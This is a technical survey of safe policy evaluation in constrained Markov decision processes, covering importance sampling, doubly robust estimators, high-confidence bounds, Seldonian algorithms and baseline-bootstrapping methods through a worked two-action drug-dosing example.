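# Estimating policy values under cost limits in constrained Markov decision processes: guarantees for fixed data and for adaptively collected data

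## Constrained decision processes and what it means to evaluate a policy safely

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions under a limit on harm or expense. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system and picks an action. The action brings a reward and a cost, and the system moves at random to its next state. The aim is to maximize the average total reward while keeping the average total cost within the limit. A typical example is a self-driving car that should arrive early without using too much fuel or driving dangerously.

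A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and policy evaluation means estimating how much reward and cost a policy brings. The reward and cost could be calculated directly if the system's probabilities were known, but they almost never are. The estimates therefore have to come from data, and their reliability depends on how the data were collected.

### The model

In the finite-horizon version, the system runs in episodes of $H$ steps, each of which begins in the same state $s_1$. There are finitely many states and actions. Action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ brings an average reward $r_h(s,a)$ and an average cost $c_h(s,a)$, and leads to state $s'$ with probability $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ to every action in every state at every step. Its expected total reward and expected total cost over an episode are

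$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c_h(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

and the problem is to make $J_r(\pi)$ as large as possible subject to $J_c(\pi)\le \ell$, where $\ell$ is the cost limit. With several kinds of cost, each has its own limit.

The limit applies to the expected cost, so single episodes may exceed it. The limit can still cap the probability of a disaster. If an episode's cost is 1 when the disaster happens and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals that probability.

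Some papers set a lower limit on the constraint signal instead of an upper limit on cost. For example, *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a signal whose expected total must not fall below a threshold. The two forms are equivalent, because requiring a signal $g$ between 0 and 1 to total at least $\alpha$ over $H$ steps is the same as requiring a cost $1-g$ to total at most $H-\alpha$. Here, a cost is always something to keep low.

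The standard reference for the framework is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which most later papers cite for their definitions. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The book's examples include flow and service control in a queue.

### An example with two actions

The smallest useful CMDP has one state, one step and two actions, such as a mild and a strong dose of a drug. The cost is a side effect, and the cost limit is 0.35.

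| | Mild action | Strong action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a cost of 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chosen by the behavior policy | 90% | 10% |
| Chosen by the target policy | 50% | 50% |

The behavior policy is the one that produced the existing data. The target policy is the one whose reward and cost somebody wants to know. Their expected costs are

$$J_c(\text{behavior}) = 0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.5=0.14,\qquad J_c(\text{target}) = 0.5\times 0.1+0.5\times 0.5=0.30,$$

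and their expected rewards are 0.44 and 0.60. Both policies respect the limit, and the target policy is clearly the better of the two. But a person who has only the behavior policy's records does not know the numbers 0.1 and 0.5, and has to infer them.

The target policy is also suboptimal. A policy that picks the strong action with probability $x$ has expected cost $0.1+0.4x$, which reaches the limit of 0.35 at $x=0.625$, where the expected reward is 0.65. No deterministic policy within the limit does as well, because always taking the mild action has expected reward 0.4, and always taking the strong action has expected cost 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

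The need for randomness is a general feature of CMDPs. In an ordinary decision process, one can start at the last step and work backwards, picking the best action in each state. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, note that the principle behind this method may fail once there is a constraint. It can fail because whether a policy can take a costly action in one state and stay within the limit depends on how much cost it incurs everywhere else. The amount of randomness can stay small, at least when rewards are discounted by a constant factor. For that case, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that, with $M$ constraints, some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy.

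### The linear program

The search for the best policy is a linear program, meaning the maximization of a linear function under linear constraints, and this becomes visible once one describes a policy by where it goes instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure $q_h(s,a)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ with action $a$ at step $h$. An episode contains exactly one such pair per step, so $q_h(s,a)$ is also the probability of that pair. By linearity of expectation, $J_r(\pi)=\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)$, and the same holds for $J_c$ with the costs. Both are linear in $q$, whereas in terms of the action probabilities they contain products across steps. The only remaining question is which tables of numbers $q$ some policy can actually produce, and the answer is linear too: the entries are nonnegative, all episodes begin in $s_1$, and the visits to a state at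 step $h$ equal the visits that flow into it from step $h-1$. The whole problem is then

$$\max_{q\ge 0}\ \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,c_h(s,a)\le \ell,$$

$$\sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mathbf{1}\{s=s_1\},\qquad \sum_a q_h(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}p_{h-1}(s\mid s',a')\,q_{h-1}(s',a')\ \text{ for } h\ge 2.$$

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, recover the policy from a solution by dividing each entry by the total for its state, so that $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$. The formula is undefined where that total is zero, but *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, for the discounted version, that any choice of action will do in such a state because the policy never reaches it. In the two-action example, the solution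 $q$ has two entries, 0.375 for the mild action and 0.625 for the strong one.

The program takes $p$, $r$ and $c$ as known. Without them there is nothing to feed a solver except estimates.

### Evaluation by running the policy

On-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's rewards and costs by running it for $n$ episodes and averaging the results. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the conventional method but say it can be slow and expensive. In the system that cools Google's data centers, one step takes five minutes, so a test of a million steps would take more than nine years.

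A further objection, which matters more under a cost limit, is that evaluating the target policy requires running it, and every test episode incurs that policy's costs.

How many episodes does a test need? An average alone cannot settle whether a policy respects its limit, because the average might be low by luck. A confidence bound is a number computed from the data that lies above the true value (or below it, for a lower bound) with a stated probability. For $n$ independent episodes whose total costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, provides one: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

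$$J_c(\pi)\ \le\ \hat J_c+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat J_c$ is the average observed cost. Suppose the target policy in the example shows an average cost of exactly 0.30. For the 95% upper bound to come down to 0.35 the square root must shrink to 0.05, which takes 600 episodes. These would bring about 180 side effects, against 84 if the behavior policy had stayed in use. Sharper bounds need fewer episodes, but the test is never free. And the 180 belong to a policy that turns out to be acceptable. A tester who tried "always strong" in the same way would exceed the limit from the first episode to the last and learn of it only along the way.

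### Evaluation from other policies' data

Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from episodes generated by a different policy, called the behavior policy. If the records already exist, the estimate adds no cost. But the average cost in those records is about 0.14, which is correct for the behavior policy and far too low for the target policy. An estimator has to correct for this mismatch, for instance with importance weights, which weight each episode by the probability of its actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behavior policy.

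No correction can supply information that is missing from the data. In the example, about 60 of the 600 logged episodes contain the strong action, and those 60 are the only evidence about half of the target policy's behavior. If the behavior policy had never picked the strong action, the data would be consistent with any cost for it between 0 and 1. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the target policy would visit. The usual minimum condition, which Chen and colleagues also state, is that the behavior policy gives positive probability to every action the target policy might take.

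A positive probability can still be tiny, so many guarantees use a number instead of a yes-or-no condition. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (Madhow, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) defines this number as the smallest probability with which the behavior policy reaches any state-action pair that the target policy can reach. In the example, it is 0.1. It can become very small over many steps, because the behavior policy may have to take several rare actions in a row to reach an important state.

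Old records require no new data collection, but they are sometimes useless for evaluating a target policy. Chen and colleagues argue that the mismatch between the records and the target policy often leaves a bias that is hard to remove, so practitioners still rely on fresh data. Fresh data can come from the target policy or from a behavior policy designed for the evaluation.

### Fixed and adaptive data collection

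Under fixed data collection, every behavior policy is fixed before any data are observed. The policies may differ, for example between hospitals, but the episodes are still independent of one another. Under adaptive data collection, the behavior policy for episode $i$ may depend on all data from episodes $1$ to $i-1$. Madhow and colleagues define the two settings this way and say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to study policy evaluation in the adaptive setting for processes with more than one step.

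The adaptive setting is more realistic for much data. Doctors prescribe based on their experience with earlier patients. Engineers testing a self-driving car revise its policy after an intervention. Algorithms that explore an unknown system sample more from the parts they have seen least, which tends to give better coverage than any policy chosen without knowledge of the system.

Suppose that in the two-action example a cautious operator halves the probability of the strong action after every side effect. The visit count of the strong action, meaning the number of episodes that contain it, now depends on the costs observed so far. If side effects happen to occur early, the operator will tend to try the strong action fewer times afterwards. The episodes are therefore no longer independent, as the form of Hoeffding's inequality above requires.

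A second problem concerns the propensity, the probability with which the behavior policy chose the action it took. In the operator's scheme, the propensity of the strong action shrinks towards zero. *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) identifies vanishing propensities as a main reason adaptive data are harder to use, and notes that earlier work on learning policies from records mostly assumed a single fixed behavior policy. Some guarantees for fixed data collection therefore fail when the data are collected adaptively, while others still hold but need a new proof.

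### Three tasks under one word

The literature applies the word "safe" to three different tasks, and a guarantee for one of them says little about the others.

*Certifying a policy* means asking whether the data show that a given target policy respects the limit. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) observe in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* that this amounts to off-policy evaluation of the cost. It is harder than counting a classifier's errors on the training data, because a new policy leads to states and actions that the old records may hardly contain. A cautious answer is "yes" when an upper confidence bound on $J_c$ lies below $\ell$, and "not shown" otherwise. In the example, the policy does respect the limit, by a margin of 0.05, but a small data set may well fail to show it.

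Choosing a policy means using the data to find a new policy with high reward and an acceptable cost. Le and colleagues study this task with logged data, which may come from policies that broke the limits. The search favors policies whose costs are underestimated by chance, an error that does not arise when certifying a single policy named in advance. Suppose the records contain 60 episodes with the strong action, and only 24 of them show a side effect, a rate of 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. (A count this low or lower occurs about 8% of the time.) Even if the estimate for the mild action is exactly right, the linear program will now choose a policy that takes the strong action with probability 0.83. The true expected cost of that policy is 0.43, well above the limit. A bound for one policy named in advance therefore does not cover a policy chosen by search, which needs either a bound that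 holds for all candidates at once or a final check on fresh data.

When the task is gathering data, the limit applies to the behavior policies while they run, whatever anybody later does with the data. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, stress that their constraint must hold throughout learning, not only for the final policy. Stated in terms of costs, it requires that after every episode the behavior policies' total expected cost so far exceed what a known baseline policy would have incurred by at most a set fraction. Chen and colleagues also use a relative limit, but they compare the behavior policy with the target policy. They avoid a constant limit because it may be impossible to meet, as any limit below 0.1 would be in the example.

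A policy can meet one of these standards and fail another. If the baseline is the policy already in use, with an expected cost of 0.14, and the tolerance is 20%, then the average cost during data collection can be at most 0.168 per episode. Running the target policy in every episode would break that rule because its expected cost is 0.30, even though this is within the limit of 0.35.

A measure of total violation can either let episodes below the cost limit offset those above it or count only the excesses. Suppose a learner alternates between "always strong" and "always mild" for 100 episodes. The expected costs average 0.30, so the signed deviations from the limit of 0.35 sum to −5 and show no violation. If only the excesses count, the total violation is 50 × 0.15 = 7.5. Efroni and colleagues analyze both measures for algorithms that learn as they collect data. They permit violations during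 learning if the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and their bounds on the excesses alone are the stronger of the two. Zuo and colleagues argue that only the excesses should count where harm is irreversible. Their example is automated anesthesia, where an unusually low dose in a later episode does not help the patient who received too much.

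## 2000 to 2017: Importance sampling and high-confidence bounds from fixed logs

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the policy that generated the logged episodes and the target policy. It requires only the action probabilities of both policies, not a model of the system.

### Weighting episodes and steps

Let $b$ be the behavior policy, and let $\tau$ stand for the states and actions of one episode. The probability of $\tau$ under a policy is a product of that policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio:

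$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}=\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{b_h(a_h\mid s_h)}.$$

This is the importance weight. The estimator multiplies each logged episode's total cost by its weight and averages the products. If $C(\tau)$ is the expected total cost of an episode with these states and actions, the expected value of one product is

$$\sum_{\tau:\,P_b(\tau)>0}P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,C(\tau)=\sum_{\tau}P_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau)=J_c(\pi).$$

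The first equality requires coverage. The left-hand sum omits episodes that the behavior policy cannot produce, so the target policy must not produce them either. With coverage, the estimator is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true value. In the example, the weights are 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the mild action and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the strong one, and the expected product is 0.09 × 0.56 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.30.

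This derivation treats each episode separately, so unbiasedness requires only correctly recorded propensities, not independent episodes. Independence matters for the variance of the average, which for $n$ independent episodes from one behavior policy is the variance of a single product divided by $n$.

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, applied this classical technique to multi-step decisions and improved it. A cost at step 2 cannot depend on the action at step 7, so there is no reason to multiply it by the step-7 ratio. Their per-decision estimator weights each cost only by the ratios up to its own step:

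$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\rho_{1:h}\,c_h,\qquad \rho_{1:h}=\prod_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k)}{b_k(a_k\mid s_k)},$$

where $c_h$ is now the observed cost. Dropping the later ratios leaves the expected value unchanged because each of them averages 1 given the past: $\sum_a b_k(a\mid s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)/b_k(a\mid s)=1$. Again, the argument stays within one episode.

A third version, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. A single huge weight then appears in the denominator too, so it distorts the estimate less. The estimate is biased, but the bias vanishes as the data grow. With one logged episode the weight cancels, so the estimate in the example has expected value 0.14, the behavior policy's own cost.

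Precup and her co-authors compared the estimators on 100 randomly generated processes, each with 100 states and two actions. Plain importance sampling was slow and noisy, and the weighted version did much better. The per-decision estimator was fairly efficient in the long run when the behavior policy chose both actions equally often, but slow when it mostly chose the action that the target policy mostly avoided. Tree backup, which does not use propensities, performed best overall. It fills in the actions not taken with current value estimates, and it converges to the right values even if the behavior policy keeps changing, as long as every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data. Many adaptive schemes meet this condition. But convergence in the limit does not provide the bound on the error after 600 episodes that a safety test requires.

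### Reducing the variance with a model

The doubly robust estimator combines importance weights with a model's predictions. Let $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ be a prediction of the target policy's total cost from step $h$ onwards, after action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\hat V_h(s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\hat Q_h(s,a)$. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start with $D_{H+1}=0$ and work backwards through the episode:

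$$D_h=\hat V_h(s_h)+\frac{\pi_h(a_h\mid s_h)}{b_h(a_h\mid s_h)}\Big(c_h+D_{h+1}-\hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)\Big).$$

The estimate is $D_1$, which equals the per-decision estimator when $\hat Q=0$. For any other $\hat Q$, the prediction is added once and subtracted once, and the two terms cancel on average over the behavior policy's choice of action, so even a bad model causes no bias.

The cancellation requires a model that does not depend on the episode being evaluated. Jiang and Li fit the model on one part of the data and apply the formula to the rest, or rotate the parts. If the episodes are independent, any split works. If they are not, a model fitted on later episodes may depend on earlier ones, because the earlier outcomes influenced which actions were taken later.

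Jiang and Li split the variance into contributions from the choice of actions, the state transitions and the random rewards. A good model removes only the contribution from the choice of actions. In the two-action example, a single importance-weighted cost has variance 1.19, of which 0.54 comes from the choice of action and 0.65 from the randomness of the side effect. A perfect model reduces the variance to 0.65. A crude model that predicts a cost of 0 for the mild action and 1 for the strong action raises it slightly, from 1.19 to 1.24. The cost of an on-policy episode has variance 0.21.

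Without further assumptions, no unbiased estimator can eliminate the remaining variance. Jiang and Li derive a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator for processes in which the state is the entire history so far, and the doubly robust estimator attains this bound when its model is perfect. The bound still contains squared importance weights, so policy values remain hard to estimate from long episodes.

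In their experiments on mountain car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the doubly robust estimator was more accurate than plain and weighted importance sampling for all four target policies. On a sailing task, weighted importance sampling did as well as the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

### 15,000 logged rounds or 600 new ones

Certifying a policy also takes a confidence bound, and weighted costs can exceed 1. If $n$ independent weighted costs lie between 0 and $W$, the square root in Hoeffding's inequality gains a factor of $W$:

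$$J_c(\pi)\le \hat J_c+W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives the corresponding lower bound on reward. With on-policy costs, $W=1$, and it takes 600 rounds to certify at 95% confidence that a policy with an estimated cost of 0.30 is within the limit of 0.35. The number of rounds needed is proportional to $W^2$, so logged costs with $W=5$ require 25 times as many, about 15,000.

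Part of that number is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the data. The empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance, and a normal approximation uses the variance alone. If the estimate is exactly 0.30 and the sample variance equals the true one, the example requires roughly these numbers of rounds:

| 95% upper bound | Logged, importance sampling | Logged, doubly robust with a perfect model | On-policy |
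|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoeffding | 15,000 | 15,000 | 600 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 5,100 | 3,400 | 930 |
| Normal approximation | 1,300 | 700 | 230 |

The doubly robust estimator does not tighten the bound from Hoeffding's inequality, because its values run from −2.2 to 2.8, which is still a range of 5. All nine numbers depend on the assumption that rounds are independent.

Longer episodes require far more data. Over ten such steps, the largest weight is $5^{10}$, almost 10 million. With total cost scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about $6\times10^{16}$ logged episodes. The per-decision estimator cuts the largest possible value by a factor of 8 and the number of episodes required by a factor of 64, but that number is still impractical. An episode has the largest weight only if all ten actions are strong, which happens about once in 10 billion episodes under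 the behavior policy. A typical episode, with one strong action and nine mild ones, has a weight of 0.025.

### Cutting off the tail

The same problem appears in the mountain car data that Thomas and his co-authors used, where returns lie between 0 and 1 and episodes last at most 20 steps. Across 100,000 episodes, the importance-weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the best upper bound they could compute for such returns was about $10^{9.4}$. From these data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gives −129,703. Both bounds are correct but useless, since a return cannot be negative.

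Their remedy is to replace each weighted return $X_i$ by $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$ for a threshold $c$. This can only lower the expected value, so a lower bound for the clipped returns is also one for the originals. In its simplest form, with a single threshold, the bound is

$$J_r(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar Y$ and $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ are the mean and sample variance of the clipped returns. The enormous possible maximum has disappeared from the formula, and on the mountain car data the bound rises to 0.154. A low threshold discards real reward and a high one loosens the last term, so Thomas and colleagues choose $c$ on a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound on the others. The episodes may come from several behavior policies. They must be independent, though, both for the inequality itself and so that the threshold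 does not depend on the data to which it applies.

Clipping lowers the estimated cost, but a safety test needs an upper bound. One solution is to scale the total cost to lie between 0 and 1, treat one minus the cost as a reward, and subtract that reward's lower bound from 1. This also prevents missing coverage from making the target policy look safer than it is. Suppose the behavior policy never takes the strong action. The weighted costs then average only 0.05, because the strong action contributes nothing, and the target policy looks very safe. The weighted values of one minus the cost average 0.45, which implies a cost of 0.55, exactly what the target policy would incur if the strong action always caused a side effect.

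### Choosing a policy and testing it once

A policy found by search needs a final check on data not used in the search. Testing two candidates on the same data can raise the chance of wrongly accepting at least one to $2\delta$, and a real search involves far more than two.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore split the log. Their algorithm uses a fifth of the episodes to choose a single candidate policy, favoring policies it predicts will pass a later test. It uses the remaining four fifths to test once whether the lower bound on the candidate's performance reaches a level set by the user. If the candidate passes, the algorithm returns it; otherwise it returns "no solution found". The split works because the episodes are independent, which makes the choice of candidate independent of the test data. Under adaptive collection, this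 independence can fail because the outcomes in one part may have influenced the behavior policies in the other.

They offer three ways to compute the bound:

- The clipped inequality above needs no assumption beyond the decision process and independent episodes, and it is very cautious.
- Student's t-test treats the average as normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples.
- The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed weighted returns, with replacement, and reads the bound off the spread of their averages.

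*High Confidence Policy Improvement* calls the algorithm "safe" when it uses the clipped inequality and "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, which rest on false but reasonable assumptions. In a simulation with 100,000 repetitions on data with a long upper tail, the clipped bound never failed. The t-test's error rate started below the permitted 5% and approached it as the sample size grew, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout.

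That reassuring result concerns lower bounds. A small sample usually misses the long upper tail, so the average comes out too low, which is cautious for a lower bound on reward but dangerous for an upper bound on raw cost. In 20 logged rounds of the two-action example, there is a 36% chance that no round combines the strong action with a side effect. If, in that case, two rounds with the mild action show a side effect, the t-test's 95% upper bound on the cost is about 0.12, far below the true 0.30. If the test is applied to one minus the cost instead, missing the tail makes the cost estimate too high, which is the cautious direction.

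With a cost limit, a candidate policy must pass two tests, one for reward and one for cost. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the procedure to $d$ signals by allowing each bound an error probability of $\delta/d$. The probability that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of these, $\delta$, even if the failures are related, so all the tests can use the same episodes. Each bound still requires those episodes to be independent of one another.

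In the example, an even split leaves 2.5% for each test. The cost test then needs about 18,400 logged rounds instead of 15,000. The reward test, which must show that the target policy's reward of 0.60 exceeds the behavior policy's 0.44, needs only about 1,800 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. If the split is instead 4% for the cost test and 1% for the reward test, the cost test needs about 16,100 rounds and the reward test about 2,250.

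Satija and her co-authors tried the procedure on 100 random grid worlds with pits, using the doubly robust estimator and the t-test. They counted a failure whenever the new policy did worse than the baseline policy on either signal. The failure rate stayed below the permitted 10% for every amount of data, from 10 episodes to 2,000. Maximizing a weighted sum of the signals without any test failed often, however much data there was. (Their main proposal is a different method, baseline bootstrapping, which limits changes to the baseline policy where data are scarce.)

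Repeating the test weakens its guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* also describes an incremental version that runs the procedure repeatedly, and it originally bounded the probability of an error over $k$ rounds by $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $k\delta$. At $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. The somewhat tighter bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ would follow if the rounds were independent, but they share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether it holds. Once an accepted policy starts to collect the next batch, the log is also adaptive, and later work, mostly from 2021 on, had to repair these tests for that case.

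### Two kinds of promise

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, turned the test into a general standard for learning algorithms. A Seldonian algorithm, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, takes data $D$ and returns a solution $a(D)$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g_i(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta_i$$

for every measure $g_i$ of undesirable behavior that the user specifies. For a cost limit, $g(\pi)=J_c(\pi)-\ell$. The requirement applies to the algorithm, across all the data sets it might have received, so the person who designs the algorithm has to prove it and the user only has to choose $g_i$ and $\delta_i$.

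Their example for sequential decisions is insulin dosing in a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the undesirable outcome is low blood sugar. A standard algorithm's reward function penalized low blood sugar, but the algorithm still often proposed treatments that made it more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with three to six months of data. If its failure probability was the same in every trial, no failures in 200 trials implies that this probability is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, at least for this simulator.

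The guarantee bounds how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable policy, and "no solution found" never counts as a failure. It does not bound the share of returned policies that are unacceptable. If the search always proposes candidates that break the cost limit, the test will reject at least 95% of them, but every policy it accepts will break the limit.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make a different promise, about the expected cost. They start from a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose expected cost is known to be at most the limit $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_1$ about which nobody knows whether it is safe. In between lie the policies

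$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \min\big(\pi_1(a\mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid s)\big).$$

As $\beta$ increases, the policy changes from the safe policy to the optimized policy. In the two-action example, with the behavior policy as $\pi_0$ and the 50–50 target policy as $\pi_1$, setting $\beta=2$ gives a policy that takes the strong action 29% of the time at an expected cost of 0.21. The method raises $\beta$ step by step and stops before the importance-weighted average cost on the safe policy's data exceeds $\alpha$. This average includes one imaginary observation with the highest possible cost and weight.

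The resulting policy has an expected cost of at most $\alpha$ plus a term that depends on how much the chosen $\beta$ changes when one observation changes. This expectation is over both the calibration data and what happens afterwards. Suppose a procedure returns "always strong" for 30% of data sets and "always mild" for the rest. Its average cost is 0.22, below the limit of 0.35, but it exceeds the limit on 30% of data sets, and a Seldonian guarantee at 5% allows this on at most 5%. Conversely, a procedure that returns a policy with a cost of exactly 0.35 for 95% of data sets and "always strong" for the other 5% satisfies the Seldonian guarantee, but its average cost is 0.3575, which is above the limit.

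A promise about the average takes much less data. If the weights in the example average 1 and the weighted average cost is 0.30, the check at $\beta=5$, where the policy is the 50–50 target itself, becomes

$$\frac{0.30\,n+5}{n+5}\le 0.35,$$

and 65 logged rounds satisfy it, against 15,000 for Hoeffding's inequality. With so few rounds, though, the extra term may not be small. Prinster and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they filtered false claims out of medical answers: a method with a high-probability guarantee discarded more true claims than their own method based on average risk.

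The theory in Conformal Policy Control also allows each new policy to depend on the data from earlier rounds. It corrects for this dependence with weights computed from every possible ordering of the observations. Those weights require too much computation in practice, so the experiments approximate the past policies by a single mixture, and the theorem does not cover that approximation.

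## 2016 to 2021: Safe policy improvement over a baseline, from one reward to several costs

A high-confidence test accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole. If the log covers some states well and others badly, a candidate that is clearly better in the well-covered states can fail the test because of the others. Model-based safe policy improvement works state by state. It estimates the system's transition probabilities from the log, tracks the uncertainty of each estimate, and departs from the baseline policy only where the data support a change. Researchers first developed these methods for a single reward and extended them to costs in 2021.

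Most of this work has no fixed episode length and weights a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to a horizon of about 20 steps. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the total discounted reward.

### The worst case over a set of models

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a set of plausible models. A model is plausible if, for every state $s$ and action $a$, its transition probabilities differ from the estimated ones by at most $e(s,a)$, summed over all next states. With $N(s,a)$ visits to the pair, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the choice

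$$e(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N(s,a)}\ln\frac{SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

puts the true system in the set $\Xi$ of plausible models with probability at least $1-\delta$. The goal is the policy whose improvement over the baseline $\pi_b$ is largest in the worst plausible model:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{M\in\Xi}\ \big[J_M(\pi)-J_M(\pi_b)\big],$$

where $J_M$ is the expected total reward in model $M$. The baseline itself scores 0, so the solution is at least as good as the baseline whenever the true system is in the set.

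Both terms use the same model $M$, whereas the usual test compares the new policy's worst value with the baseline's best value. Petrik and his co-authors give an example in which both policies pass through a state that turns out either very well or very badly. The optimal policy earns 11 or −9, and the baseline earns 10 or −10. The usual test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the optimal policy, although it is better by 1 in either case.

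The best policy may have to randomize. In another of their examples, one action gains 1 over the baseline in one plausible model and nothing in the other, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but taking each half the time guarantees a gain of 0.5.

The problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard, because a solver for that problem could also determine whether any given logical formula can be made true. If the goal were only to minimize a single policy's value, one could find the worst model by working through the states one at a time. Here, however, changing one state's transitions affects both policies' values, by amounts that depend on how often each policy reaches that state, and therefore on the transitions chosen everywhere else.

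The problem becomes tractable if the baseline's own transitions are known exactly, since the baseline's value is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm assumes this, and it gave the best results in most cases in their simulation of energy trading with a battery. But Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that the assumption removes all uncertainty from the model if the baseline has some chance of taking every action.

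### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Laroche and his co-authors replaced the search for the worst model with a rule about visit counts. Their algorithm, SPIBB, works as follows:

1. Count the visits to each state-action pair and estimate a model $\hat M$ from the observed frequencies.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than $N_\wedge$ visits as uncertain.
3. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every uncertain action.
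4. Give the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.
5. Recompute the values under the new policy and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

An example with four actions in one state shows the effect. The last column gives a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it.

| Estimated value | Enough visits? | Baseline | SPIBB | Variant |
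|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The action with an estimated value of 4 looks best, but it was tried so few times that the estimate may be high by chance, so its probability stays at 0.2.

In the drug example with 600 logged episodes, about 60 contain the strong action. At a threshold of 100, SPIBB keeps the baseline's 10% probability of choosing that action, so it returns the baseline unchanged. At a threshold of 50, SPIBB can change the probabilities of both actions, and it always picks the strong one without accounting for its expected cost of 0.5.

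The guarantee concerns reward only. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value falls short of the baseline's by at most

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^{S}}{\delta}}-\big[J_{\hat M}(\pi)-J_{\hat M}(\pi_b)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the estimated improvement. It cannot be negative, because the baseline is one of the policies that SPIBB may choose.

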